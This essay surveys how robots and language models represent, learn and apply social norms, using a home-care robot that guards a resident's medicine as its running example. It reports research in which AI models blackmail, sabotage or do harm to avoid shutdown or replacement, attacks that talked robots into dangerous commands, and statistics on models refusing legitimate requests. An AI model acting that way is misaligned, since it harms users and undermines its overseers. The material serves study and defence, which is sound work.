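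In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues describe what robots might do without this kind of reasoning. One follows a stranger down the street when asked. Another, on duty in the common room of a care home, leaves to go with a single resident. A builder asks a third for one more plank, and it tears one off the neighbour's fence.

Writing out roles and norms for every house would be tedious. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, avoid this by separating norms from the places where they apply. They define an institution as a set of roles, actions, objects and norms, such as "a buyer must pay a seller". A separate set of links, called a grounding, ties the institution to particular people and things. For example, children playing football in a meadow ground the goalposts in two trees. A care agency could write "a carer must not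 discuss medicine with a visitor" once, and then tell each robot only who lives in the house and who visits. But the framework gives each person a single role, which would be awkward for a daughter who is both a visitor and a carer.

### When norms conflict

The robot has a duty to answer a guest's question and a duty to keep the medicine private, which requires not answering. In the simplest deontic logics, these duties together imply that the robot ought to both answer and not answer. Anything follows from a contradiction, and whatever follows from a duty is also a duty, so every action becomes a duty, including harmful ones.

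Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by letting the robot break norms and penalizing it when it does. Each norm has a weight and a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A program turns each formula into an automaton, a simple device that changes state as events occur to track whatever part of the past matters to the norm. The care robot in the earlier simulation kept losing track of whether it had consent, and an automaton for "until she withdraws consent" would have kept track of it. At every time step the planner either keeps or suspends each norm, and suspending one adds its weight to the total penalty. The planner looks for the course of action with the lowest expected total.

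Suppose the home-care robot has three norms with made-up weights: not to disclose the medicine without consent (10), to answer a guest (2), and to disclose the medicine in an emergency (50).

| Situation | Cost of refusing | Cost of telling |
|---|---|---|
| No consent, no emergency | 2 | 10 |
| Consent, no emergency | 2 | 0 |
| No consent, emergency | 2 + 50 = 52 | 10 |

The robot refuses to tell the curious neighbour but tells the paramedic, which still incurs a penalty of 10 for breaking a confidence. It therefore has a violation on record that it could explain to the resident afterwards, whereas a robot using the defeated-norm scheme would have violated no norm.

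The exact wording of a formula also matters. If the duty is to answer a guest immediately, offering to ask the resident when she wakes carries a penalty of 2, the same as a flat refusal. If the duty is to answer eventually, and the resident agrees, the offer carries no penalty.

One weakness of weights is that small violations add up. Suppose each unanswered question counts separately, and the robot expects a guest to ask six times. Refusing every time would carry a total penalty of 12, but answering at once would carry only 10, so the guest could get the answer by nagging. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) allows for strict priorities as well as weights. Rules with the same priority trade off against each other, but no amount of obedience to a lower rule can justify breaking a higher one. If confidentiality ranked above answering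 guests, the robot would keep refusing however often the guest asked.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their planner on a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that shared two rooms with a person. Its norms, with the penalty for violating each, were to keep the rooms clean (1), not to talk to people who are already talking (5), to avoid damage to itself (200) and not to let anyone get hurt (40,000). In one scenario, broken glass is on the floor, and at each step the person has a one-in-eight chance of walking into the room. Leaving the glass for even one step carries a penalty of 1 for the mess plus 5,000 for the risk of injury (40,000 × 0.125). Vacuuming it up damages the robot, which carries a penalty of only 200, so the robot vacuums.

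In another version, the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone. Interrupting the call carries an expected penalty of about 4. Leaving the glass where it is forever adds a penalty of 100, because the planner counts each step's violations at 99% of the step before, and 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The total of 104 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass. If the planner used 99.9% instead, the penalty for the mess would be 1,000, and the robot would damage itself to clean the floor. This seemingly technical setting can therefore change the decision, and Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether later violations should count for less.

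### Answering "why?" and "what if?"

The 2019 work on justifications uses the example of a shopping robot whose owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot has enough money for only one. It could walk out with both, but its rule against stealing outranks its rule to bring everything back, so it buys the glasses.

When someone asks the robot why it did not bring everything, it constructs a course of action in which it did. It finds that this would have meant leaving with something unpaid for, compares the rules that each course breaks, and replies that the alternative would have broken more important ones. The person can then ask which rules those were. If no alternative exists, the robot says that doing otherwise was impossible, and if the question rests on a mistake, it corrects the mistake. When asked why it bought the glasses, it says that it could have bought the watch without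 breaking a more important rule, whereas a person might have made up a reason.

Kasenberg and colleagues had 89 people read such dialogues online. The readers found them easier to understand than either a bare statement that the alternative was worse or a literal translation of the formulas. They also trusted the robot more than readers did with the literal translation, but the increase in trust over the bare statement fell just short of statistical significance. The dialogues were text, and the study used no physical robot.

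The home-care robot could explain its refusal to the neighbour in the same way. It could say that it could have told him, but she has not agreed, and the rule requiring her agreement matters more than answering guests. This reason comes from the same comparison of 2 with 10 that led the robot to refuse.

*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents a companion system that answers "what if?" questions. A person says "suppose you didn't have to" do something, and the planner works out what it would have done without that rule and which rules it would then have broken. If the person likes the result, they can say "make it so" to make the change permanent. The system varies norms, not facts, but a question such as "What if she were unconscious?" would need only the same calculation with the emergency switched on, which gives 52 against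 10.

People can also give this system new norms directly, by saying "you must" or "you mustn't". The new norm takes priority over the old ones, whoever states it, so a visitor could say "You must tell me what she takes" and outrank the resident. Kasenberg and colleagues recognize the danger of malicious users, and suggest letting only trusted people remove norms and making some moral norms impossible to remove. Those measures would not be enough here, because the visitor's norm would outrank the old one without removing it.

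### Teaching a norm in words

People in the same household will not all teach a robot the same thing. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a program that keeps track of the disagreement. It turns each sentence into a record of a behaviour, its context, how permissible the behaviour is and how common it is. "You should not steal" fills in how permissible stealing is, and "People sometimes steal" fills in how common it is. A robot that heard carers gossip about prescriptions could therefore record that they do it without concluding that it may do the same.

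The program combines evidence using Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability theory that can leave some belief uncommitted. Each possible status of a behaviour gets an interval. The lower number measures the evidence for that status, and the upper number is 1 minus the evidence against it. Before anyone has said anything, the interval runs from 0 to 1. This distinguishes having no evidence from an even split between people who disagree, which a single probability of 0.5 cannot do.

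Olson and Forbus give each sentence a weight of 0.9 and leave 0.1 uncommitted. Suppose the resident says, "Don't tell visitors what I take." The interval for "forbidden" becomes 0.9 to 1. Then a visitor says, "You can tell visitors what she takes." The two statements contradict each other with weight 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which the method throws away. That leaves 0.09 for "forbidden", 0.09 for "optional" and 0.01 uncommitted, out of a total of 0.19. The interval for "forbidden" is now:

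0.09 ÷ 0.19 = 0.47 up to (0.09 + 0.01) ÷ 0.19 = 0.53

The interval is narrow and close to the middle, which is how the program represents disagreement. But if a second visitor agrees with the first, the interval for "optional" moves to between 0.91 and 0.92. The program counts a norm as believed when the midpoint reaches 0.9, so two visitors can outvote the resident, even though the medicine is hers. Olson and Forbus store the source of each statement, so a later version could give the resident more say, but the version they tested gives every person's statements equal weight.

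The program was taught 100 sentences, half about what people should do and half about what people do. It recognised all of them as statements about norms, but also misclassified 4 of 135 other sentences as norms. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. This shows that it can take in and combine simple instructions in text. The test did not assess whether the norms were good, and it did not involve a robot.

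### Who sets the weights

The most obvious objection to the calculation for the home-care robot is that its weights are arbitrary. Kasenberg and Scheutz also had to choose their weights in advance, and Briggs and colleagues accept that norms and their relative weights vary between cultures.

The exact weights often don't matter. For example, any emergency weight above 8 makes the robot tell the paramedic. Somebody still has to decide the order of the weights, but a designer who gets it roughly right will get the right decision.

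One answer is to learn the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* keeps the written formulas and estimates their relative importance from demonstrations. This brings back some of the problems of imitation. If carers gossiped with one visitor in ten, the robot would learn that confidentiality matters less than the carers would say it does.

Another answer is to ask people. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 participants pictures of everyday scenes and had them type what one is supposed to do or is not allowed to do there. For a robot nurse, they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people involved. These norms are only a starting set, and people then correct the actions the program proposes, first on a screen and later in virtual reality, before anyone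 uses a physical robot.

The results suggest that prohibitions will be harder to collect than duties. Participants named fewer prohibitions and agreed on them less, and people in a second study were slower to recognise them. However, more than half of the most common prohibitions turned up in at least one other scene, compared with one in eight of the duties. A prohibition written down for one scene may therefore be useful in others.

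Defenders can add that a learned system also balances privacy against helpfulness, but in a way nobody can locate. A family that objects to the 10 can at least see it and argue about it.

### Emergencies, real and claimed

Neither F(tell | no consent) nor its exception defines an emergency, and even a perfectly written rule does not help if the robot mistakes an unconscious woman for a sleeping one. Malle and colleagues concede that a robot given the rule "if C, then A" still has to recognise C, and that spoken instructions always leave both C and A underspecified. In 2019 they thought machines could not recognise complex social situations, and they proposed restricting robots to places such as nursing homes, where designers could list reliable signs of each situation. Vision-language models have since made recognition much easier, but the Claude models that controlled a simulated robot still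 often misinterpreted their surroundings.

Explicit systems can allow for uncertainty in what they perceive. In *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016) attach a confidence to each rule and each observation. For example, someone in a kitchen asks their robot for something to cut a tomato with. The rule that sharp-edged objects will do has a confidence of 0.8, and the robot is 0.95 sure that the object in front of it has a sharp edge. Its confidence that the object is a suitable tool is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

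Kasenberg and Scheutz left situations that the robot can only partly observe to future work, but a similar calculation is possible for emergencies. If the robot puts the probability of an emergency at *p*, refusing has an average penalty of 2 + 50*p*, and telling has a penalty of 10. Telling therefore has the lower penalty when *p* is above 0.16. A visitor could find out about the tablets by running in shouting, if that raised the robot's estimate of *p* to one in six.

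That may be the right policy, since a needless refusal could kill the resident, while a needless disclosure would embarrass her. A designer who wanted the robot to wait for even odds could lower the weight from 50 to 16, and the robot would still tell the paramedic in a clear emergency. Whoever chooses the weight should know that it represents how serious it is to withhold help and also affects how easily people can fool the robot.

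### Cases nobody wrote a rule for

Critics call written rules brittle because they fail when something happens that the designer did not anticipate. *An AI Ethics Course Highlighting Explicit Ethical Agents* summarises the supporters' view that an explicit ethical agent could reason from its principles about such situations. Both can be right, depending on the principle. "Do not disclose without consent" gives the wrong answer for the paramedic, but "prevent serious harm" covers the case even if nobody had paramedics in mind. However, the general principle is harder to apply, because the robot has to work out what counts as harm.

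Sarathy and colleagues propose comparing new situations with old ones. Their kitchen robot is about to bring someone a knife from behind and has no rule for this, so it searches its memory for situations with a similar structure. The closest match, with a similarity score of 0.4465, is a person who creeps up on someone and hits them with a baseball bat. Attacking someone this way is wrong, so the robot revises its plan to call out first. The closest match is now someone who warns people while carrying a hot saucepan past them. This is acceptable, so the robot goes ahead.

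The idea is attractive, but the first comparison was close. A surprise bouquet of flowers scored 0.4285, and a slightly different description of the scene might have ranked it first. The robot would then have approached silently with the knife. The example is also a proof of concept with only three remembered situations.

Adding a rule for every new exception slows planning. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, planning time grows exponentially with the number of norms. With 20 norms, there are more than a million ways to keep some and suspend others at each time step, and a household robot would need far more than 20. Malle and colleagues suggest comparing an action only with the norms for the current context. Most duties belong to a single context, so this should greatly shorten the list, provided the robot has recognised the context.

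*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) cites proposals to use language models to discover and reason about norms, partly because older symbolic methods were rigid. Language models can also write the rules that a logic program reasons from. In an example from *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), there are reasons both for and against giving a treatment. A language model expresses each reason as a conditional obligation and adds a third rule, that the reason for treatment takes precedence when a certain further fact holds. A logic program then derives that the treatment ought to be given. The derivation is sound if the third rule is correct, but that rule came from the language model.

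### Correct and unkind

A robot can follow all its norms and still behave badly. Olson and Forbus mention an elder-care system that asks a woman about her husband, who has just died. The question breaks none of the system's norms unless someone has given it one about bereavement.

Or suppose the visitor is the resident's son, who has flown in because he is afraid she is dying. Replying "I am not permitted to tell you" leaves his question unanswered and incurs a penalty of 2. Offering him a chair and promising to ask her as soon as she wakes may incur the same penalty, in which case the planner would rank the two replies equally, even though the second is kinder.

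Defenders of written norms propose adding another norm. The vacuum cleaner already had one against interrupting, and a duty to comfort people in distress, with a weight of 3, would raise the penalty for the curt refusal to 5. This works only for the kinds of kindness that someone remembers to include. The new norm would also have to be worded so that the planner couldn't satisfy it by saying "there, there" to everyone.

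Briggs and colleagues agree that the wording of a refusal matters a great deal, so they argue against end-to-end neural dialogue systems, which turn speech directly into a reply without evaluating what the phrasing implies. Today's language models produce far more tactful wording than the templates in any of the systems above, so a designer might let the planner decide and leave the phrasing to a language model. Somebody would then have to check the phrasing too, because a considerate refusal such as "I'm sure she'd rather tell you about her heart tablets herself" still reveals what the tablets are for.

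## Combining examples with stated reasons and rules

A designer can also train the language model on norms written in words, instead of pairing it with a planner. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a document, known as a constitution or model specification, that describes how their models should behave, and they use it in training alongside examples of good conduct. Researchers have measured the effects of such training on text agents, which are language models that read messages and operate software, but not on robots.

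### Examples with reasons in them

In 2025, Anthropic put AI models into fictional workplace dilemmas and found that some would blackmail an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behavior out of its models. The researchers compared several training datasets on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

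The team first tried plain demonstrations. They generated situations much like the traps used in the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved correctly, and fine-tuned the model on them. Misconduct fell only to 15%.

They then generated new answers with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most effective instruction was to be open about uncertainty, reject deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the answers. These answers still avoided misconduct but also discussed why. In one, a system with an incentive to alter performance data objected that this would falsify records, and looked for a proper way to complain that the performance measure was unfair. Training on such answers cut misconduct to about 3%.

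The most efficient dataset consisted of advice to users facing a dilemma of their own, in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. It contained no traps for the model itself. Training on three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or a piece of one) worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of reasoned answers to traps, which had reduced misconduct to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did best on Anthropic's broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

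Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results fit that conclusion but do not isolate the reasons as the cause. The extra instruction may have changed the advice in the answers as well as how fully it was explained. A model also rewrote each piece of advice with the relevant section of Claude's constitution in view, and when the team skipped this step, misconduct was 19%. The rewrite may have improved the reasons or just the advice. A cleaner experiment would keep the same advice and remove the explanations.

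### Reasons learned by imitation

The model learned to give reasons the same way it learned to refuse, because supervised fine-tuning treats an explanation as more text to reproduce. This is still imitation learning, but the demonstrators also explain their responses.

That undermines the simple choice between imitation and explicit norms. Malle and colleagues objected that systems that learn only from behaviour cannot identify which norm favoured an action or notice that two norms conflict. Claude now does both in its text. After the advice training, the model went through five options in its answer to the blackmail scenario, rejected the threat as a manipulative use of private information, and accepted the shutdown as a decision the company was entitled to make.

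But this training doesn't produce a list of norms that an engineer can inspect and edit. In the home-care example, the planner's designer could find the weight of 10 on confidentiality and change it. To change how much priority a fine-tuned model gives confidentiality, someone has to write new examples, retrain the model and test the result.

Reasons can help an imitator distinguish between rules that fit the observed actions equally well. For example, the 20 recordings of carers refusing to discuss a resident's medicine fit "never tell visitors" and "tell only with consent" equally well. If carers who follow the consent rule mention consent in 60% of their refusals, and carers who follow the other rule mention it in 5%, one refusal that mentions consent multiplies the odds in favour of the consent rule by 12. Someone who initially thought "never tell" three times as likely as the consent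 rule would now think the consent rule four times as likely as "never tell".

Reasons may also help when a language model decides what to do, because an explanation that comes before an action is part of the input the model uses to produce that action. The team had switched off the model's private reasoning in these experiments, so the explanations were the ones the user sees. These results don't show whether the stated reason is the one that drives the decision.

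### Learning the principles before the examples

A model can also learn the reasons first, from documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its fine-tuning on conversations. In this stage, the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss the principles in its specification and why they hold.

In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other to a liking for American things. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one specification, and then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability specification then preferred cheaper options in art, transport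 and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. The fine-tuning had covered none of these subjects.

A care agency could therefore get different robots from the same recordings, depending on how the documents explained the carers' refusals to share a resident's information. If the reason given was the resident's right to decide who knows, the robot might tell a daughter who had permission. If the reason was the agency's fear of lawsuits, it might turn her away.

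Li and colleagues then tried a more serious test, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that another system may replace it and has a chance to do harm to prevent this. They wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations without tool use.

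| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a demanding comparison because its examples already contained reasoning. The documents still helped a great deal, and they let the models reach a given score with 10 to 60 times fewer examples.

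The advantage may disappear when there are many examples. As the team increased the number of examples towards 80,000, Qwen3-32B's misconduct came close to zero with or without the documents, provided the examples included reasoning. Either enough examples with reasoning can replace the documents, or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

They used the same method to compare three versions of a specification with five rules: the bare rules, the rules with many subrules, and the rules with an explanation of the values behind each. The last two versions were equally long. Both additions reduced misconduct, but, at least for these models and these five rules, explanations did more than subrules to stop the models from misusing their own safety policies to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this kind of reasoning appeared 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with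 explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

### A few contrary examples

In the autumn, other researchers tested how robust this training is (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*). They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares out the work by fixed criteria, such as who has had the fewest runs, or by hiring the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about clerks that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies chose the same crew. When the policies later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

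The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

The 164 examples had so much influence because they were the only demonstrations that distinguished the two policies, and all of them favoured the cheaper crew. The other 8,028 fitted both policies equally well. Even so, a few demonstrations outweighed millions of words about what a clerk should do. A care agency that trained a robot on documents about confidentiality and then on real recordings would have to worry about even two careless conversations in a hundred.

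Baines and colleagues also repeated the email-agent experiment on Qwen2.5-32B. With the documents, misconduct was 6% when the set had no contrary examples, 31% when contrary examples made up 2% of it, and 67%, the model's starting rate, when they made up 20%. Without the documents, misconduct was already 65% with 2% contrary examples. The documents therefore protected the model, but much less than Li and colleagues had reported. Qwen3-32B deteriorated more slowly.

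In another experiment, the team demonstrated only five of the seven charter clauses that could decide a case. Documents about all seven raised obedience to the two undemonstrated clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. A home-care robot will often face situations that nobody has demonstrated, so a success rate near 50% is not reassuring. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in a simple artificial task, and the commercial laboratories may have better methods.

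Evidence also conflicts on whether the effect survives later training. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained one model on 340 million tokens of fictional documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on documents about systems that behave badly. After both were trained to reason about mathematics and code, they did not differ on average when tested as agents. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless conduct, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. OpenAI's documents also told stories about AI without teaching a specification. The principles may last only if later training rewards them too.

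### Constitutions for robots

Developers can also put a robot's rules in the prompt, which the language model reads each time it makes a decision. People can then read and edit the rules without retraining the model. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a way to write such rules automatically.

One method starts with an ordinary photograph from a robot's camera. A model that takes in images and text proposes a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator makes the change. The first model then invents several contexts for the scene, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules that prohibit the bad instructions. One such rule is that the robot must not point a running chainsaw at any living being. The method builds a constitution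 from thousands of these rules, adding a new rule only if the existing ones neither cover it nor conflict with it.

In the amendment procedure that follows, a language model generates a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to allow for it, and repeats this until it can find no more exceptions. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. "Never tell visitors" could gain an exception for paramedics in the same way, but only if the model generated a situation involving them.

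The ASIMOV benchmark contains the generated situations and others based on hospital injury reports and science fiction. The model judges whether an instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The researchers compare its answers with human judgements. They also ran an adversarial version, in which they prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but to follow its constitution strictly.

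| What Gemini 1.5 Pro had in its prompt | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 science-fiction rules after two rounds | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 robot rules after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline score of 84.3% is therefore less impressive than it seems. In normal use, the best constitution overall added only about four percentage points to the model's score without one. The large gain came in the adversarial version, where the model without a constitution had no rules to rely on and also had to answer a different question. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this put it at a disadvantage.

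Amendment improved most of the generated constitutions but made Asimov's laws worse. It also made some constitutions very long. The best-performing one has nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, so it is slow for a robot to process and hard for a family to check. The 32 science-fiction rules did almost as well with about 12,500 characters.

Like the newer ASIMOV-Jailbreak, the benchmark tests a model's answers, and no robot acted on those answers. A robot that correctly answers a written question about knife safety may still hand a knife to a toddler.

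### A second model that checks the plan

The rules can also go in a separate component that checks the main language model's proposals before the robot acts on them. Suppose the main model in the home-care robot plans to greet the visitor, offer tea and answer the question about tablets. A checker built from logical rules would compare each step with F(tell | no consent), find that the last step breaks it, and send the plan back. The language model can then suggest a wide range of actions, since none takes effect until it passes the check.

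A logical rule works well for a step labelled "tell". But the considerate refusal that revealed the heart tablets would be labelled "decline politely", so it would pass the rule. Catching it requires checking what the sentence means, which in practice takes a second language model. The designer then loses some of the certainty that made the logical rule attractive.

Sermanet and colleagues tested a checker of this second kind on seven driving situations from an earlier attack on robots, in which attackers had persuaded the main model to accept commands such as driving into a pedestrian. The checker received the camera images and the command, and judged whether the command was acceptable. With no constitution or special prompting, it got five right. It got all seven right when the researchers asked it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real. It also got all seven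 right with some constitutions, in one case without this extra prompting, but with others it still got five.

Much of the benefit thus came from adding a check by a second model. Seven cases are too few to rank the constitutions, and the test assumed that nobody had tampered with the checker. The benefit also depends on what information the checker receives. If someone hands a robot a bomb and calls it a cake, no constitution will help if the robot receives only text. In the house, a checker that receives only the words "she said I could know" likewise cannot tell whether they are true.

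### Language models as stand-ins

Robotics researchers who already had systems for explicit reasoning saw a more limited use for language models. In *Scarecrows in Oz*, Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023) proposed using these models as temporary stand-ins for components that nobody has built properly yet. They compared this to "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person does part of a robot's job, such as transcribing speech, so that researchers can study something else. They called the stand-ins Scarecrows, after the Oz character who has no brain.

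One example is DIARC, a robot architecture used in many of the field's experiments. DIARC has to turn a sentence into a logical expression before it can reason about it, and then turn its decision back into English. Both steps relied heavily on hand-written rules, a substantial obstacle for newcomers whose projects were about something else, such as emotion or moral reasoning. A short prompt to ChatGPT produced the right results on sample sentences. The robot's own modules could still do the moral reasoning.

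Williams and colleagues did not want the stand-in to take over the whole conversation. They argued that language models put fluency ahead of accuracy and morality, which is especially serious in robots because people find robots persuasive. They added that the risks differ between components. But even a translation step can matter morally. If the model translated "Is she still on those heart pills?" as small talk, the robot would never check the request against the rule about medical information.

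Language models have become far more accurate since 2023, and those used as stand-ins are becoming permanent parts of robots, as Google DeepMind's planning models show. In *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction* (Matuszek, Williams and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers accept that people will use such models on robots outside the laboratory. They still describe the models as black boxes about which it is hard to guarantee anything, and they set out what researchers should disclose to engineers, users, buyers and regulators. A nurse, for instance, may have no say in whether the hospital uses a medicine-delivery robot, but should know how a language model affects what the robot does. None of the papers they reviewed mentioned where the models' training data came from.

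### Rules that do not deserve obedience

A model that has learned to respect rules may respect bad ones too. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) classified the reasons a rule might not bind someone: the authority may be illegitimate, the rule may be unjust or absurd, officials may apply it unfairly, or the person may have a good reason for an exception. They used a language model to generate 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule, including some about good rules for comparison. In one request, the user is a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule.

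Eighteen model configurations from seven families declined to help with 75.4% of the requests about bad rules. This figure includes sympathetic answers that did not help the user. Some requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system, so refusing them may be sensible. But the models also declined to help with 59.6% of the requests that did not call for such knowledge.

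The models were somewhat sensitive to the quality of the rule. They helped with 24.6% of the requests about bad rules and 4.2% of those about good ones. In 57.5% of the cases about bad rules, they discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, but they often still refused. The true figure is probably lower than 57.5%, since the GPT-5.4 model that classified the answers flagged such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Grok 4 was more permissive and helped with 58.0% of the requests about bad rules, but it also helped with 33.5% of those about good ones, so a more permissive model is not the solution.

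Pattison and colleagues tested finished models, so they couldn't establish which part of the training caused the refusals. Lazar, the philosopher among them who leads this research, suggests in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that training a model to obey its own rules also leads it to enforce other people's rules on its users. That is plausible, but testing it would require training otherwise identical models with and without the rules.

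Suppose the care agency's instructions forbid residents to go into the garden after four o'clock. Somebody wrote the rule during an icy January, and it is now June. A resident asks the robot to help her go out for an hour of sun. A robot with the habits that Pattison and colleagues measured might agree that the rule is silly and still refuse. Briggs and Scheutz's robot would do no better, because it checks whether an action breaks a norm, not whether the norm is a good one. Its supervisor could at least find the garden rule and delete it.

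### Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

People often describe Anthropic as relying on judgement and OpenAI as relying on rules. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, gives more space to specific rules and to whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Li and colleagues relate the two documents to two hypotheses about how models handle new situations. One is that a model can work out what to do if it understands the reason for a rule. The other is that values are too vague to constrain the model, so more detailed rules work better.

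Anthropic and OpenAI differ in degree. Anthropic keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, and OpenAI explains the purpose of many of its rules and lets users change some defaults. From the start, OpenAI also warned against needless refusals. In one of its examples, the model should answer a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them.

Lazar prefers Anthropic's approach and calls OpenAI's more juridical. While preparing the refusal study, he asked both companies' systems to help find people who had sought advice online about evading unjust rules. OpenAI's Codex refused, whereas Claude explained its reluctance and agreed to help once he had answered its concerns. In the study itself, five configurations of GPT-5.4 helped with no more than 10.8% of the requests about bad rules, and Claude and Gemini were the best at telling good rules from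 bad. But the companies' models differ in much besides these documents, so we cannot conclude from the scores that the documents caused the difference. Li and colleagues made a direct comparison and found that explanations and extra subrules both help, but they used short specifications of their own, and the team came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

Anthropic's document also limits how far Claude should act on its own judgement. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight over its other ethical aims, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. In Scheutz's example, a patient wakes in agony while the robot cannot contact its supervisor. A rule against giving medication without approval would leave her in pain. A robot guided by Anthropic's text would have to judge whether giving a harmless painkiller, and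 reporting it as soon as the connection returned, would undermine oversight. It might decide to give her the painkiller, but the hospital could not be sure of that in advance.

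## Whether a robot should talk as a human would

All the methods described so far take their standard from people. Behaviour cloning copies what carers did, Delphi predicted how crowdworkers judged other people's conduct, and designers who write norms down usually start with what a person in the robot's position ought to do. This is sensible if people want the robot to behave as a good human would, but in some situations they don't.

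### The same dilemma with a robot in it

In 2015, Malle's group ran two online experiments, with 316 participants between them, that put a robot and a human in the same dilemma. A runaway rail car will kill several people unless whoever is at the switch diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to divert the car. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) summarise the blame judgements in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*: people blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, but less for diverting the car.

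Later studies, including one in Japan, found the first of these differences again, but people often blamed the robot and the human about equally for diverting the car. The robot's appearance also mattered. When researchers showed pictures of the agent, participants blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing than for diverting the car, but they blamed a humanlike robot, an AI with no body and a human more for diverting it. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) likewise reports that people judge a machine more as they would judge a human when they think it has more agency. A manufacturer might therefore change how people want its robot to behave by giving it a more human face.

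People sometimes prefer a robot to save fewer people. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 participants, who judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing the two people who had caused it. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people judged a human lifeguard no more harshly for one choice than for the other. The same review reports that people accept a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but object when a machine makes it, even if the circumstances and results are identical. Yet they allow both human and machine nurses to disobey an order that might violate the patient's autonomy.

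The nursing example shows a problem with imitation. Suppose a care agency's recordings include a nurse properly giving a sedative to a confused resident who is refusing it. A robot that copied the nurse perfectly would do something the family accepts from her but objects to from a machine. Removing examples of bad care from the recordings would not prevent this, because the nurse did nothing wrong. A designer who wrote down the nurse's rule would make the same mistake, but could correct it by adding that only a human may make this decision.

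Most of this evidence comes from people's reactions to short stories about rare emergencies. A difference in blame also doesn't always mean a difference in norms. Starr and colleagues think people apply broadly similar norms to humans and machines but blame them to different degrees. People's expectations of robots may also be mistaken, or may just reflect how few robots they have encountered. An agency that puts robots into people's homes has to deal with those expectations either way.

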